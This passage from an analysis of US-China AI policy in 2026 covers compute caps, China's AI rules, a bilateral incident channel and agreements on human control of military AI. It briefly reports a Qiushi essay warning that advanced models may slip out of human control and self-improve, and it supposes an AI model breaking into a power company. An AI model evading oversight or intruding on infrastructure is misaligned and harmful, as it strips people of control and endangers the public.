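A China that expects to keep gaining would oppose the equal cap even if it removed the danger, because China's future would then be worth only 47. If the cap halved the danger, China would accept it only if it put the chance of catastrophe above 40 percent. A trailing state can therefore take the risk seriously and still refuse a limit that fixes its rank.

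China's behaviour fits this pattern fairly well. It supported measures that did not change the ranking or that promised better access to technology, and its commentators attacked the measure that might have preserved the American lead. Meta also fits the pattern, since it was gaining on the leaders when it rejected a coordinated slowdown.

The evidence is incomplete because the US government hasn't proposed an equal cap, so Chinese officials have had no reason to reveal what they would accept. They may have criticised Amodei in public while hoping that American companies would slow down anyway. An American offer to limit both countries' training, with the export controls suspended, would be a much better test of China's position. If China refused even that, the most likely reasons would be that it expected to overtake the US or objected to foreign inspection.

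### Chinese rules for Chinese developers

In November 2026 the Chinese authorities showed more concern about powerful AI. On 3 November the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, according to the news site ifeng.

The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that the most advanced models were showing signs of slipping out of human control, and raised the possibility that AI could improve itself so rapidly that humanity might not survive. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said no outlet of comparable authority in China had used stronger language about existential risk.

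*Qiushi* is better evidence of official thinking than the *Global Times* because the party uses it to explain doctrine to its own officials. But an essay doesn't oblige anyone to act, and this one may also have had another motive. It appeared in the month when Trump visited China, and its emphasis on safety would have helped Xi present his country as the more responsible power. The belief explanation would be stronger if the new standards actually delayed a Chinese model.

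China already had rules that partly controlled the release of AI models. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The main aim was to control information, and the rules require content to reflect "core socialist values". They exempt models that companies don't offer to the public in China, so a developer can train a more powerful model and use it internally without going through this process.

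China's domestic limits on AI are weak evidence of whether it would accept a limit agreed with the US. The Chinese government controls its domestic rules and can relax them whenever Chinese companies seem to be falling behind. An international limit would probably require foreigners to inspect data centres or count chips. Similarly, Biden required developers to report to the US government but never offered to let China check their work.

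If the new law heavily burdened Chinese developers but not their American rivals, it would be evidence against the national-champion explanation. The announcement doesn't make clear whether it will, because life-cycle standards could require anything from paperwork to a halt in training.

### The incident channel

Trump rejected a slowdown but accepted more modest cooperation with China. During Xi's state visit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, at talks before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that threatened national security.

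Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that those earlier talks included what China's Commerce Ministry called the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade negotiations. American and Chinese officials had already discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024, during the Biden administration.

The White House announced that both leaders would call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese State Council's version of the agreement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still used the term "AI".

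Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

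Even a well-designed channel would be a marginal case of restraint, because it sets no condition on building or releasing a model. But it could still prevent a disaster. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company, a prompt warning might persuade Beijing that the break-in was an accident and not an attack. Amodei welcomed the channel, and both governments did too, probably because it required little of them and didn't change who was ahead.

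The Trump administration tried to limit what dialogue with China might lead to. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and the US asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. Trump wanted AI development to stay exactly as it was, according to n-tv's *China und USA richten Hotline für KI-Vorfälle ein* (2026). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Xi insisted the technology must develop under human control.

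Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described somewhat wider ambitions in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. He also predicted they would have to manage new kinds of risk as AI advanced (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Sharing test methods could reduce the danger without slowing either country, though it might also reveal how far ahead one was.

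Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US had tightened its chip controls just beforehand. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting the same day, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

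The US, the leader in AI, resisted common rules that China, the challenger, asked for, as an explanation based on their competitive positions predicts. But the US was already the leader when it signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China, so leading doesn't by itself make a state refuse international agreements.

A commitment to keep humans involved in military decisions has survived the change of US president, but it does not prevent either country from building more capable models. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two years later Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to an interview with Bessent reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The newer agreement covers many more decisions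 but is weaker, since a person can take part in a decision without controlling it.
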